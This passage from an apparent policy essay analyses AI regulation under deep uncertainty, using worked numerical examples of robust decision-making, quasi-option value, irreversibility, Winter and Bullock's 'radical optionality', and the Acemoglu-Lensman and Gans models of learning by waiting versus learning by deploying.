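A real application may need thousands of runs, but twelve are enough to show how the method works. They combine three probabilities of harm (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5), two losses from harmful systems (300 and 600), and two rates at which a test catches harmful systems (80% and 60%). The false alarm rate stays at 20%. A policy "fails" in a run if it is worth less than restricting, which is always worth 0. The first figure in each cell below is the value of studying first with one test.

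| Probability of harm | Loss 300, test catches 80% | Loss 300, test catches 60% | Loss 600, test catches 80% | Loss 600, test catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 / 41 | 49 / 38 | 49 / 40 | 38 / 33 |
| 0.3 | 29 / 27 | 13 / 17 | 13 / 24 | −19 / 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 / 13 | −23 / −3 | −23 / 8 | −77 / −24 |

With one test, studying first fails in four of the twelve futures. It never fails when the probability of harm is 0.1. At 0.3 it fails only if the loss is high and the test is weak, and at 0.5 it fails if either is true. Its largest regret is 77, compared with 60 for restricting, so a regulator using minimax regret would now restrict the systems.

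The failures come from harmful systems that the test misses, so a second test might help. The second figure in each cell is the value of a revised policy with two tests. Their errors are independent, they cost 10 in total and add no extra delay, and the regulator permits the systems only if both are clear. This policy is worth up to 14 less in the favourable futures, but it fails in only two futures instead of four, and its largest regret is 24.

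Both remaining failures occur when the probability of harm is 0.5 and the tests are weak. The next study therefore only has to tell that combination apart from the others, which doesn't require a precise estimate of *p*. The regulator could find out whether the tests are weak by trying them on systems with known faults, much as Srivastava proposed with planted refund requests. If the tests caught 80% of the faulty systems, the two-test policy would succeed in every future in the table.

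Helgeson also cautions that conditions found by working backwards from one policy may not suit another. In the table, for instance, test quality has no effect on a policy of permitting at once, which fails when the probability or the size of the harm is too high. Analysts therefore have to repeat the search for each serious candidate policy.

An early RAND study applied the method to climate policy, comparing a carbon tax, subsidies for low-emission technology, both together and neither, in a model with 30 uncertain inputs and 1,611 futures. The tax and subsidies together proved robust, both by minimax regret and by the number of futures in which they did well. According to Lempert and colleagues, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has drawn increasingly on such methods for about 25 years. The methods are also used in energy policy, and *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety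 policies* cites a 2025 application to state support for nuclear power in Britain.

### Attempts to apply these methods to AI

Work on AI governance has mostly recommended such methods. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in the field, and suggests testing regulatory ideas in models of interacting firms and people before governments adopt them. These simulations would be used more to discover side effects and how people adapt to a rule than to predict the future. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* asks public bodies to adopt arrangements that would remain usable whether AI progress slowed, continued at its present rate or sped up, but acknowledges that it does not test its framework empirically.

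Two works from 2026 go further and report results. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) simulates an organisation that repeatedly decides how much authority to give an AI system while seeing only imperfect signs of its reliability. It compares an adaptive rule with simpler ones when the system is unreliable, noisy, improving or reliable. The adaptive rule delegates less when the system's behaviour deteriorates and more as the evidence improves. This is roughly what the rule was designed to do, so the result mainly confirms that it works. The model also gives the organisation a single set of Bayesian beliefs, so it leaves out the disagreement that makes uncertainty deep.

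*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, comes closer to public policy. It uses four intermediate scenarios to explore how different costs from AI risks would affect the net benefits of AI, nationally and globally. It finds that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive edge. Four scenarios can show that the cost of accidents matters, but a systematic search for the conditions in which a given policy fails would need more.

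Nobody seems to have published a full application yet, in which analysts test rival AI rules against many possible futures and revise the rules where they fail. Climate analysts could start from established models of the economy and decades of energy data, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI developers, users and criminals respond to a rule. That gap is a more likely obstacle than computing power, since analysts can run many such studies on a laptop. Building even a rough model would be a reasonable use of a learning phase.

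### Surprises outside the list

Even a good model covers only the futures its builders thought to include. All twelve futures in the table above have the same two states, benign and harmful, and differ in the same three quantities. A computer could run a million more without producing a kind of harm nobody had put into the model. Helgeson makes a similar point about orthodox decision theory, which assumes that the decision-maker has already identified every contingency that matters.

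Sensible modelling choices can exclude surprises, as they did in the climate study. Its analysts kept only futures in which the model reproduced the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use, and in which new technologies spread no faster than the fastest on record. This kept the futures plausible, but none of the 1,611 included a technology that broke the record. Anyone building a similar model for AI would have to decide whether to impose the same limit on how fast technologies spread.

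Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, relies on several models, continued learning, and deliberation that includes the public as well as experts. More participants should produce a longer list of dangers, since a nurse or a fraud investigator may know of some that a modeller does not. Helgeson notes that some decision theorists have also tried to represent a person's awareness that the list is incomplete. A regulator could add a "something else" column to its table, but it would have no basis for filling in the values.

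The objection applies at least as strongly to a single forecast, so it is no reason to go back to one. But it does limit what we can conclude from the earlier calculations. The upper bound of 70 on the value of a study assumed that a study could reveal only whether the systems caused the listed harm. A trial that revealed an unlisted harm could be worth far more, but a test for known harms would probably miss it. A regulator that can withdraw a permission has some protection even against unforeseen harms, provided it can still get the systems off the market when those harms appear.

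## Irreversible choices and the value of keeping options open

A permission is worth more if the regulator can withdraw it, and economists can calculate how much more using a method first developed for wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness whose future value to the public is uncertain. People can still develop it next year if they wait, but they cannot restore it once they have developed it. A decision-maker who expects to learn more about the land's value therefore has an extra reason to preserve it for now, even one who cares only about the average outcome.

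Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average, and treat that average as certain, will make irreversible choices too often.

### A two-period example

We can apply this to the regulator by splitting the payoffs in the worked example into two equal periods. The systems are worth +50 per period if benign and −150 per period if harmful. We use the more optimistic adviser's estimate of the chance of harm, 0.2, because at 0.3 the regulator would restrict the systems for the first period anyway. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether the systems are harmful, perhaps from laboratory research, whatever the regulator has done. These figures are illustrative and ignore the cost of the research.

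While the regulator doesn't know which kind of system it faces, permitting the system for one period is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 150 = 10. Once it knows, it permits only benign systems, and a period is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40.

| Policy | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit now, with no way to withdraw | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Restrict, learn the truth, then decide | 0 | 40 | 40 |
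| Permit now, withdraw if harmful | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Restrict, learn nothing, then permit | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If deployment is irreversible, the regulator should wait, even though permitting the systems today has a positive expected value. Waiting gives up 10 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 150 = 30 in the second. Under the general rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), a company should invest only when deferring a project costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

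The *quasi-option value* is the extra value of keeping a choice open that comes from information expected to arrive before the choice is made. In this example it is 30, the value of waiting with learning (40) minus the value of waiting without learning (10). An analyst who ignored learning would compare 20 for permitting with 10 for waiting, and would permit. Subtracting 30 from the value of permitting corrects the mistake.

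However, the regulator should not pay 30 for the research. Without it, the regulator would permit the systems at once and get 20, so research that raises the result to 40 is worth 20. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value is distinct from the value of information in the whole decision. In a yes-or-no choice like this one, quasi-option value is at least as large as the value of information. Hanemann also warned that some of his conclusions change when a decision-maker can choose any level of development between none and full.

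*Real options* analysis applies similar reasoning to business investment. A financial option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at an agreed price, and a company that could build a factory now or later has a comparable right. The standard text is Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). An earlier paper, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990), points out that with most investments, the company cannot get its money back but can delay while it waits for news about prices and costs. A company that builds today gives up the chance to wait, and should count that loss among the costs of building.

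The right to wait is worth 20 to the regulator because it raises the best available result from 20 to 40. This is less than the quasi-option value because it also reflects what the regulator would have got by acting today. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) addresses how the two concepts are related, and the OECD acknowledges that the terminology is confusing. Anyone quoting an "option value" for an AI policy should therefore say which calculation produced it.

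### How irreversible is irreversible?

If the chance of harm is *p*, irreversible deployment is worth 100 − 400*p* and waiting is worth 50 − 50*p*. The regulator should therefore permit the systems at once only if *p* is below 1/7, or about 0.14. If it could withdraw them freely, the threshold would be 0.25, as in the original one-period example. Uncertainty about the systems alone does not justify waiting, since a regulator that can undo its choice may as well take the first period's benefits.

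Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose *p* is 0.2 and the regulator's attempt to withdraw harmful systems succeeds with probability *w*. Permitting now is then worth 20 + 30*w*, which exceeds the 40 from waiting when *w* is above two-thirds. Alternatively, withdrawal may always succeed but be expensive, because hospitals and banks have to replace the systems. Permitting now is still better than waiting if withdrawal costs less than 50.

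A reliable way to withdraw a model is worth 10 to a regulator that would otherwise wait, because it raises the result from 40 to 50. The regulator might get one by forbidding developers to publish the weights and letting them offer the model only through their own computers, where they can switch it off.

The case for waiting also depends on how accurate the research is. If the regulator gets the study that flags 80% of harmful systems and 20% of benign ones, instead of the truth, waiting is worth 26. That still beats irreversible deployment, but by 6 instead of 20. If the study caught only 60% of harmful systems, the regulator would gain nothing by waiting.

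### Irreversibility on both sides

The calculations so far have assumed that the regulator can lift a restriction whenever it likes. But the OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the benefits of leaving something alone. An agency hires staff to enforce a rule, companies redesign their products to comply with it, and legislators who could repeal it have other priorities. The benefits lost while the rule is in force can't be recovered either. Winter and Bullock think the regulation of nuclear power, for example, kept out clean energy that could have prevented hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution.

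The example counts the benefits lost in the first period, which is why waiting is worth 40 and not 80, but it leaves out the chance that a temporary restriction becomes permanent. If the regulator succeeds in lifting an unnecessary restriction with probability *l*, waiting is worth 40*l*. Waiting is then better only if *l* is above one half, even when deployment is completely irreversible.

Now suppose that the government is equally bad at both kinds of reversal, so that it corrects a mistaken first choice with probability *e*, whether the mistake was to permit or to restrict. Permitting first beats restricting first by

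(50 − 200*p*)(2 − *e*).

The second bracket is always positive, so the answer depends only on whether *p* is below 0.25. This is the regulator's original threshold, because the two kinds of irreversibility cancel out. To justify extra caution in this example, somebody therefore has to show that deployment is harder to reverse than the restriction would be, not just that it is hard to reverse.

Acting and waiting can both be hard to reverse, a conflict that economists including Charles Kolstad (1996) and Robert Pindyck (2000) have studied in environmental policy. Pollution can persist for centuries, but a company can't recover the money it spends on equipment to reduce its emissions. In AI, whether a release or a restriction is harder to undo depends on the product. Nobody can recall published model weights, whereas a legislature can repeal a law against publishing them. If a chatbot runs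 on its developer's own computers, the developer can switch it off in an afternoon, but repealing a law that banned it might take years.

### When expected learning calls for less caution

The *irreversibility effect* is economists' name for the tendency to hold back from an irreversible step when information is coming. It always appears in problems like Arrow and Fisher's, where the choice is all or nothing, but not in every problem. Larry Epstein proved a sufficient condition for it in 1980. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that his theorem applies more widely than people had thought. It also adds a sufficient condition that is easier to use, which is that information is worth more to a decision-maker who has kept more flexibility. The two-period example meets this condition, because learning the truth is worth 30 to a regulator that has waited and nothing to one that has irreversibly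 deployed.

A different kind of harm can reverse the result. Suppose a system is worth 50 in the first period and 60 in the second, after its developer has improved it. It has a 0.4 chance of causing a harm of 300, but only after two periods of use, because people gradually lose the skills it replaces. The regulator can withdraw it at any time.

If the regulator expects to learn nothing, it should restrict the system in the first period and permit it in the second, which is worth 60. Permitting it in both periods would be worth 110 − 0.4 × 300 = −10. But if the regulator will learn at the end of the first period whether the system is harmful, it should permit the system immediately and withdraw it if it proves harmful, which is worth 50 + 0.6 × 60 = 86. The prospect of learning makes the regulator less cautious because it can stop before the harm builds up. The information adds 36 to the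 expected value if the regulator has permitted the system in the first period, and nothing if it has restricted it.

The case for keeping options open also depends on attitudes to time and risk, and on where information comes from. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another. In a 2000 article, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich tied the case for early precaution to society's attitude to risk. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) finds that learning about harms only by using AI generally favours faster adoption.

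Before appealing to option value, a regulator can therefore ask whether its first step would prevent it from using what it learns, and whether the harm starts at once or builds up slowly. An immediate and permanent harm, such as a dangerous model's weights becoming public, fits Arrow and Fisher's case. Gradual dependence on a system that the developer can still switch off is closer to the counterexample.

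### Waiting to legislate

Writers on AI policy have drawn opposite conclusions from this reasoning. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, uses it to argue against passing AI bills, particularly in the states. Rinehart argues that regulators hold a real option, which they can use now or keep until they know more, so the full value of a new rule includes its effect on their later flexibility. He therefore disagrees with the many people who think the gap between fast technology and slow law is a reason to hurry. He thinks the public has some protection in the meantime, because he counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and regulators already have powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

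For Arrow and Fisher, waiting means leaving the land wild, but for Rinehart it means legislators let companies keep deploying their systems. In the example, that is permitting first, which is worth 20 + 30*w*. If withdrawal usually works, this may well be the best policy. If it never works, permitting is worth 20, and a temporary restriction is better unless it is likely to become permanent. Rinehart's case therefore depends on the recall powers he mentions, which could remove a faulty product from sale but could not recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

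Rinehart also says that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". This is plausible when there is time to act after detection, but detection doesn't help with a harm that is complete by the time anyone notices it.

He acknowledges that the government's option creates regulatory uncertainty for companies. He suggests that Meta supports a federal law on children's apps partly because one clear rule is less risky for it than many state laws and court cases. According to Pindyck's work, irreversible investments are especially sensitive to risk, so a government that wants to encourage them needs stable and credible policies. In the example, if the threat of withdrawal made companies invest less and cut the first period's benefits by a quarter, permitting now with the power to withdraw would be worth 40, no more than waiting.

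### Regulation as an investment

Gibson and Tang apply real options to AI regulation, treating a rule as an investment that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon. Rinehart concentrates on the option to delay, but the other three exist only once there is a rule, so passing a law can create options as well as use one up. A government might start with a reporting duty for a few companies, extend it if the reports are alarming, change the thresholds as models become cheaper, and drop the scheme if it proves useless.

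These options are valuable only if the government would use them. Gibson and Tang ask it to monitor how well its rules work, follow developments in AI and be willing to reopen its decisions. A legislature could make this easier by giving a restriction an expiry date, because the restriction would then end unless somebody renewed it. In the example, if the restriction is certain to expire, *l* rises to 1 and waiting is worth the full 40. But a restriction on harmful systems may also lapse if nobody renews it in time.

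The advice to err on the side of caution is consistent with keeping options open when restrictions are easy to lift. It is less consistent when restrictions tend to last, because imposing one may itself be an irreversible choice.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, call their strategy of building capacity while avoiding heavy rules "radical optionality". They rest it on four assumptions:

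1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. They define this as AI that brings a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
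4. Governments will need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the systems exist.

Rinehart thinks that regulators already hold an option and should avoid using it too soon. Winter and Bullock think that much of the option doesn't exist yet, because a government without experts or access to information cannot regulate competently even if it has the legal power.

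Most of Winter and Bullock's proposals would supply information. Companies would publish some facts about their models and report more sensitive ones to a government office, and auditors would later check both. Winter and Bullock argue that reporting can take very little work. Under a federal rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Winter and Bullock also want to protect employees who report serious dangers even when no one has broken the law. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks.

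They would also spend more on testing and staff, perhaps including a reserve of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. Britain's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times as much money as its American counterpart, and they consider even the British budget far too small. They also propose protecting model weights from theft, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability can delay a release only if nobody has already stolen the model. They favour rules that agencies can update, and rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs.

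By the same reasoning, Winter and Bullock oppose broad federal bans on state AI laws. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock argue that Congress would have been unlikely to reverse the moratorium or replace it with federal rules, since only 27 of its bills became law in 2023. A state that declines to pass a bill can still pass it the next year, but a moratorium would remove that option. Someone could accept both this argument and Rinehart's advice that states wait, but the two sides would still disagree about bills like SB 53, which Winter and Bullock value for the information they produce.

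### Testing the premises

Winter and Bullock do not defend the first assumption, but their argument doesn't require it to be highly probable. In a later article, Bullock (2026) extends the period to about 15 years and says that even a small chance makes the argument "overwhelmingly strong". A small chance of an enormous change justifies some preparation, but how much depends on how much the preparation would help, which can't be inferred from the first assumption.

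The second assumption supports their reluctance to write detailed rules. They cite a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. But uncertainty about how AI will develop also makes it harder to know which capacity to build. An agency staffed to test chatbots for dangerous advice might be poorly prepared for AI systems that carry out research or run companies. General expertise and secure channels for information should be useful in more futures than a specialised test, so capacity is still worth building if it is chosen carefully.

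For the third assumption, Winter and Bullock compare AI with nuclear weapons, which even strong believers in free markets do not want private citizens to buy. The comparison supports oversight of military and other very dangerous abilities. It applies less to the many commercial uses of the same systems, and it doesn't establish what kind of oversight would work.

The fourth assumption matters most, because without it governments could wait and build capacity once they needed it. Winter and Bullock say that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers takes years, and that institutions tend to react late to exponential growth. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. If AI progresses similarly, a government's *lead time*, the time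 between deciding to act and the action taking effect, could be longer than the warning it gets.

Suppose that, in the two-period example, a regulator without capacity can neither learn the truth nor withdraw the systems. Its best choice is to permit them, which is worth 20. With capacity it can do both, and permitting is worth 50, so capacity is worth 30. If building capacity takes one period, the regulator has to start now, before it knows whether it will need that capacity.

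### Is almost unlimited spending justified?

The figure of 30 is also a limit, but Winter and Bullock come close to denying that there is one. In a copy of their essay dated 20 April 2026, they ask governments to devote "an almost unlimited amount" of money, effort and political capital to optionality. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, quotes a softer wording, "an extraordinary amount". In the April copy, they argue that a 5% chance of some positive impact on so important an invention would justify the cost of a measure "a thousand times over", even with a 95% chance that the money is wasted.

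Whether a 5% chance of some positive impact is worth 1,000 times the cost depends on how large the impact is. The benefit would have to be 20,000 times the cost, so a programme costing $1 billion would need a 5% chance of producing $20 trillion in benefits. This is conceivable if the programme might prevent a catastrophe. It is much less plausible for a small improvement in how an agency recruits, even though that would also count as "some positive impact". The importance of AI is therefore not enough to show that a particular measure would have so large a benefit.

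The argument also leaves out opportunity cost. Winter and Bullock say that only costs to innovation matter here, but a government could spend the same billion on safety research or pandemic preparedness, which might reduce some of the same risks. Experts are scarcer than money, so an engineer who joins a government testing team may leave a company's safety team. Political capital is scarcer still. If Congress passes 27 laws in a year, a bill on AI testing may displace another useful bill.

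Returns also fall as spending rises. A government's first ten AI experts may let it understand a safety report, while the next thousand would add much less per person. Spending should continue until the last dollar does no more good than it would in its best alternative use, which gives a finite budget even when the stakes are enormous.

This objection applies more to Winter and Bullock's rhetoric than to their proposals. Most of the proposals are cheap, and Clark quotes the pair as saying that the total cost is modest compared with the possible benefits. Someone who rejects near-unlimited spending could still support a few emails from developers, protection for whistleblowers and a much larger testing institute.

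### An option that nobody can exercise

Capacity was worth 30 in the example because the regulator was certain to use it. If the regulator has only a probability *w* of withdrawing harmful systems after learning the truth, capacity adds 30*w* to the value of permitting the systems. At *w* = 0 it adds nothing, however good the experts and their reports are. Governments may fail to act for reasons such as industry pressure, legal challenges and disagreement about whether the time has come.

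This is a problem for radical optionality in particular, because that policy leaves the systems on the market while the government prepares. If the regulator could learn the truth under a restriction and would then reliably lift it, radical optionality would be the better policy only with *w* above two-thirds. A regulator that was equally unreliable in both directions should still permit first if the chance of harm is 0.2, but should restrict first if it is 0.3.

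Readers of AI Frontiers, which published Bullock's article, raised versions of this objection in their comments. One wrote that optionality "assumes you'll know when to exercise the option", giving the example of many small automated decisions, such as slightly more expensive loans and CVs ranked a little too low. None of these alone would lead anyone to sue or call for a new law, but together they could do great harm. Another reader argued that a recent Supreme Court ruling had ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, and would make it hard for the commission to build an expert staff.

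Bullock concedes that he can't promise people will agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. The conditional rules in the essay partly address this problem, because legislators would agree on the condition in advance. Such rules would work best for measurable harms and less well for harms that nobody has thought of or that build up through thousands of minor decisions.

### Other criticisms and the replies

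Some critics instead fear that governments will use their new powers too readily. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that powers to collect information and hire staff are not easily abused. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, agrees with all their recommendations but doubts this reply. He notes that a sufficiently motivated government can often make a power far more forceful than its drafters imagined. Bullock also replies that companies may benefit from a competent regulator, since a sudden public demand for action could otherwise lead to crude rules.

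A more serious version of the worry is that a government could use its control over AI to entrench itself or punish opponents. Winter and Bullock largely share this worry, so they do not propose wider emergency powers. They cite a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government appears to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. The same powers might be needed in a real emergency, and they admit that the conflict between this need and the risk of abuse has no solution. They suggest, among other things, letting officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

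Flexible rules can also weaken democratic control, for example when an agency skips public consultation to act quickly. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this trade-off, but argue that an unprepared government is more likely to respond undemocratically, such as with a rushed and secret state project to build advanced AI. They object to leaving oversight to private bodies because somebody has to license those bodies, and because a voluntary group of companies can't force a reckless member to comply.

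People who favour immediate strict rules object that building capacity leaves dangerous systems in use. Winter and Bullock answer that these critics should still support capacity-building measures, which improve on the status quo and, unlike a treaty banning frontier AI development, have a realistic chance of becoming law. This is persuasive if supporting the modest measures doesn't reduce the chance of stricter ones. But Winter and Bullock also ask governments to avoid heavy regulation in the short term, and someone who puts the chance of irreversible harm above the threshold has no reason to accept that.

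## Learning by waiting and learning by deploying

The two-period example assumed that everyone would learn whether the systems are harmful at the end of the first period, even if nobody had used them. This is *learning by waiting*, in which people learn about a technology's harms as time passes or through laboratory study, without wider deployment. In *learning by doing*, they learn about those harms only by deploying or scaling the technology. This difference can turn a case for delay into a case against it.

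With the same illustrative figures and a 0.2 chance of harm, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Value if waiting reveals the harm | Value if only deployment reveals the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Permit now, with no way to withdraw | 20 | 20 |
| Permit now, withdraw if harmful | 50 | 50 |
| Restrict for one period, then decide | 40 | 10 |

Quasi-option value favours waiting only when the information arrives during the wait. A regulator that can't withdraw the systems should wait, as before, if waiting reveals the harm. If only deployment reveals it, waiting just postpones the benefits, and the regulator should permit the systems at once.

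A regulator that can withdraw the systems may accept an expected loss in the first period in order to learn. If the chance of harm is 0.3, one period of deployment loses 10 on average. But it also shows whether the systems are benign, and the regulator continues only if they are, so the second period is worth 0.7 × 50 = 35, for a total of 25. With these payoffs, deploying in order to learn is worthwhile up to a 0.4 chance of harm, compared with 0.25 when there is nothing to learn.

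### When time alone reveals the danger

The best-known economic argument for slow adoption of AI assumes learning by waiting. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster that would damage every sector using it, and some of those sectors could not switch back.

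Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If *p* is the probability that it is, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, the probability changes over time according to

d*p*/d*t* = −λ*p*(1 − *p*).

The right-hand side is negative, so *p* falls as long as nothing goes wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman summarise this as "no news is good news". In their numerical example, *p* starts at 20% and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive, so λ is 0.05. After 10 years without a disaster, *p* is about 13%, after 20 years 8%, and after 40 years 3%.

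A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output it would gain now exceeds its expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman calculate that loss by multiplying the current yearly chance of a disaster, λ*p*, by the chance that the sector cannot switch back and by the present value of what it would then lose. A sector that cannot switch back loses the old technology's output and suffers damage greater than the new technology's output. As *p* falls, switching becomes worthwhile first in the sectors with the least to lose and then in the others. Adoption should therefore be gradual, and it typically speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

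The example assumes that the old technology grows by 2% a year, that damage in a sector ranges from one to five times its output, and that half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

People should adopt a better technology more slowly, odd as that seems, because damage grows with the technology's capabilities. A sector that cannot abandon a faster-growing technology therefore suffers more damage. Faster growth also means that delay gives up a smaller share of the technology's total value, because more of that value lies in the distant future.

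Solving the condition year by year shows that the first sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology after about 9 years, compared with about 18 for the slower-growing one, because the faster-growing one overtakes the old technology sooner. After about 22 years, however, the slower-growing technology should be in use in more sectors. By year 30, it should be in use in 29% of sectors, compared with 14% for the faster-growing one.

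The result also holds only if the potential damage is large. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth should speed up adoption if a disaster would destroy less than the new technology produces. The claim that faster AI progress calls for slower adoption therefore applies only to technologies whose harms would exceed their benefits, and people who disagree about the size of the harm will disagree about whether it applies to AI.

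Private firms in this model would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be profitable for the platforms and disastrous for democracy. A single tax on all users of the technology would slow adoption but could not correct the order of sectors. A government could correct it by taxing each sector according to its expected harm, or by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

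The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people learn about the technology's risks even while no sector uses it. With growth of 2.6%, no sector uses the new technology for about 18 years, yet the probability of disaster falls from 20% to 9% over that time. This makes sense if researchers are testing the technology or other countries are using it, but otherwise 18 years without a disaster are very little evidence of safety. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they acknowledge that early adoption might increase the risk or help people learn about it.

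### When only adoption reveals the danger

Gans makes the opposite assumption, that a regulator can learn whether AI is harmful only if people use it. In his model, the regulator chooses what share *x* of possible users adopt AI in each of two periods. If the systems are harmful, the regulator notices after the first period with probability *x*, so only full adoption guarantees that it learns the truth.

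Suppose, again for illustration, that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, that harmful systems also cause damage of 4, and that the regulator multiplies second-period payoffs by 0.9 because they arrive later. Benign systems are then worth +1 and harmful ones −3, the same proportions as +100 and −300 in the worked example.

Without learning, adoption is worth 1 − 4*p* per period, so the threshold is still 0.25. If the regulator can reverse adoption, full adoption in the first period is worth

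(1 − 4*p*) + 0.9(1 − *p*) = 1.9 − 4.9*p*,

because the regulator continues with the systems only if they prove benign. This is positive when *p* is below about 0.39. Partial adoption is never better, since each additional user improves the regulator's knowledge at no lasting cost.

If adoption is irreversible, the regulator can expand the systems in the second period but cannot shrink them. A plan to start with a share *x*, and to expand to everyone if no harm appears, is worth

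*x*(1 − 4*p*) + 0.9[(1 − *p*) − 3*p*(1 − *x*) − 3*px*²].

The first term is the payoff in the first period, and the terms in square brackets are the payoff in the second. In the second period, benign systems in full use earn 1. If the systems are harmful, the regulator fails to notice with probability 1 − *x*, expands them and loses 3. With probability *x* it notices the harm but cannot remove the systems from a share *x* of users, and loses 3*x*.

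The best starting share is (1 − 1.3*p*)/(5.4*p*), capped at 1, which means full adoption when *p* is about 0.15 or lower. When *p* is above about 0.29, even the best version of the plan has a negative value, so the regulator should not start.

The table compares the best first-period adoption under these assumptions. For contrast, the last column shows the best first-period adoption if a perfect laboratory test will reveal the truth before the second period.

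| Probability of harm | No learning | Only adoption reveals harm, reversible | Only adoption reveals harm, irreversible | Laboratory reveals harm, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| 0.20 | Full | Full | 69% | None |
| 0.28 | None | Full | 42% | None |
| 0.35 | None | Full | None | None |
| 0.45 | None | None | None | None |

When adoption is irreversible, learning by doing brings the decisions of optimists and pessimists closer together. A regulator that puts the probability of harm at 0.2 would adopt fully if it could not learn from adoption, but holds back almost a third of users if it can. One that puts the probability at 0.28 would not adopt at all without learning, but lets in 42% of users to find out more. If a perfect laboratory test is on the way, both regulators should wait.

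Gans's January 2024 draft gives different cutoffs. Its formula for the reversible cutoff has a minus sign where the payoffs require a plus. The minus sign would put the cutoff at 0.61, but full adoption at that probability loses 1.1 on average. The draft also puts the upper cutoff for irreversible adoption at about 0.33. Above that probability, the regulator would no longer want to expand after a quiet first period, but the plan as a whole already loses on average above 0.29. Gans published the article in *Economic Policy* in 2025, and the formulas are worth checking there before quoting them.

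Economic Policy's summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, goes further than the model by claiming that when only real-world use can reveal harms, there is no reason to delay adoption and a new reason to accelerate it. This is true only if adoption is reversible and *p* is low enough. If adoption is irreversible, learning by doing gives optimists a reason to slow down. A sufficiently pessimistic regulator should not adopt in either case.

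Governments can also move the cutoffs by preparing to limit the damage. If preparation halved the damage from 4 to 2, reversible adoption would be worthwhile up to a probability of harm of 0.66 instead of 0.39. Gans suggests spending on education, social security and cyber-security. He also proposes an archive of historical records with tamper-proof timestamps, so that people could later tell genuine documents from AI forgeries. Such spending can partly replace learning. At a 0.3 chance of harm, the ability to learn is worth 0.43 when the damage is 4, but only 0.27 when it is 2.

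### Testing on a few users first

In Gans's model, a regulator needs many users to learn much, because a trial on 1% of them detects harm only 1% of the time. Yet his opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage. Whether this works depends on how much a small trial can reveal.

In the two-period example with a 0.3 chance of harm, a trial on 1% of users has an expected loss of 0.1. If the trial is certain to reveal whether the systems are harmful, the average gain in the second period is 35, so the trial is worth 34.9, compared with 25 for deploying the systems to everyone. If it reveals harm only 1% of the time, as in Gans's model, a trial that shows no harm leaves the probability of harm at almost 0.3. The regulator would still restrict the systems, so the trial would be worth −0.1.

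A small trial also reduces the problem of irreversibility. Even if the trial's users could never give up the systems, harmful systems would cause a loss of 1.5 in the second period instead of 150. The informative trial would then be worth about 34.5.

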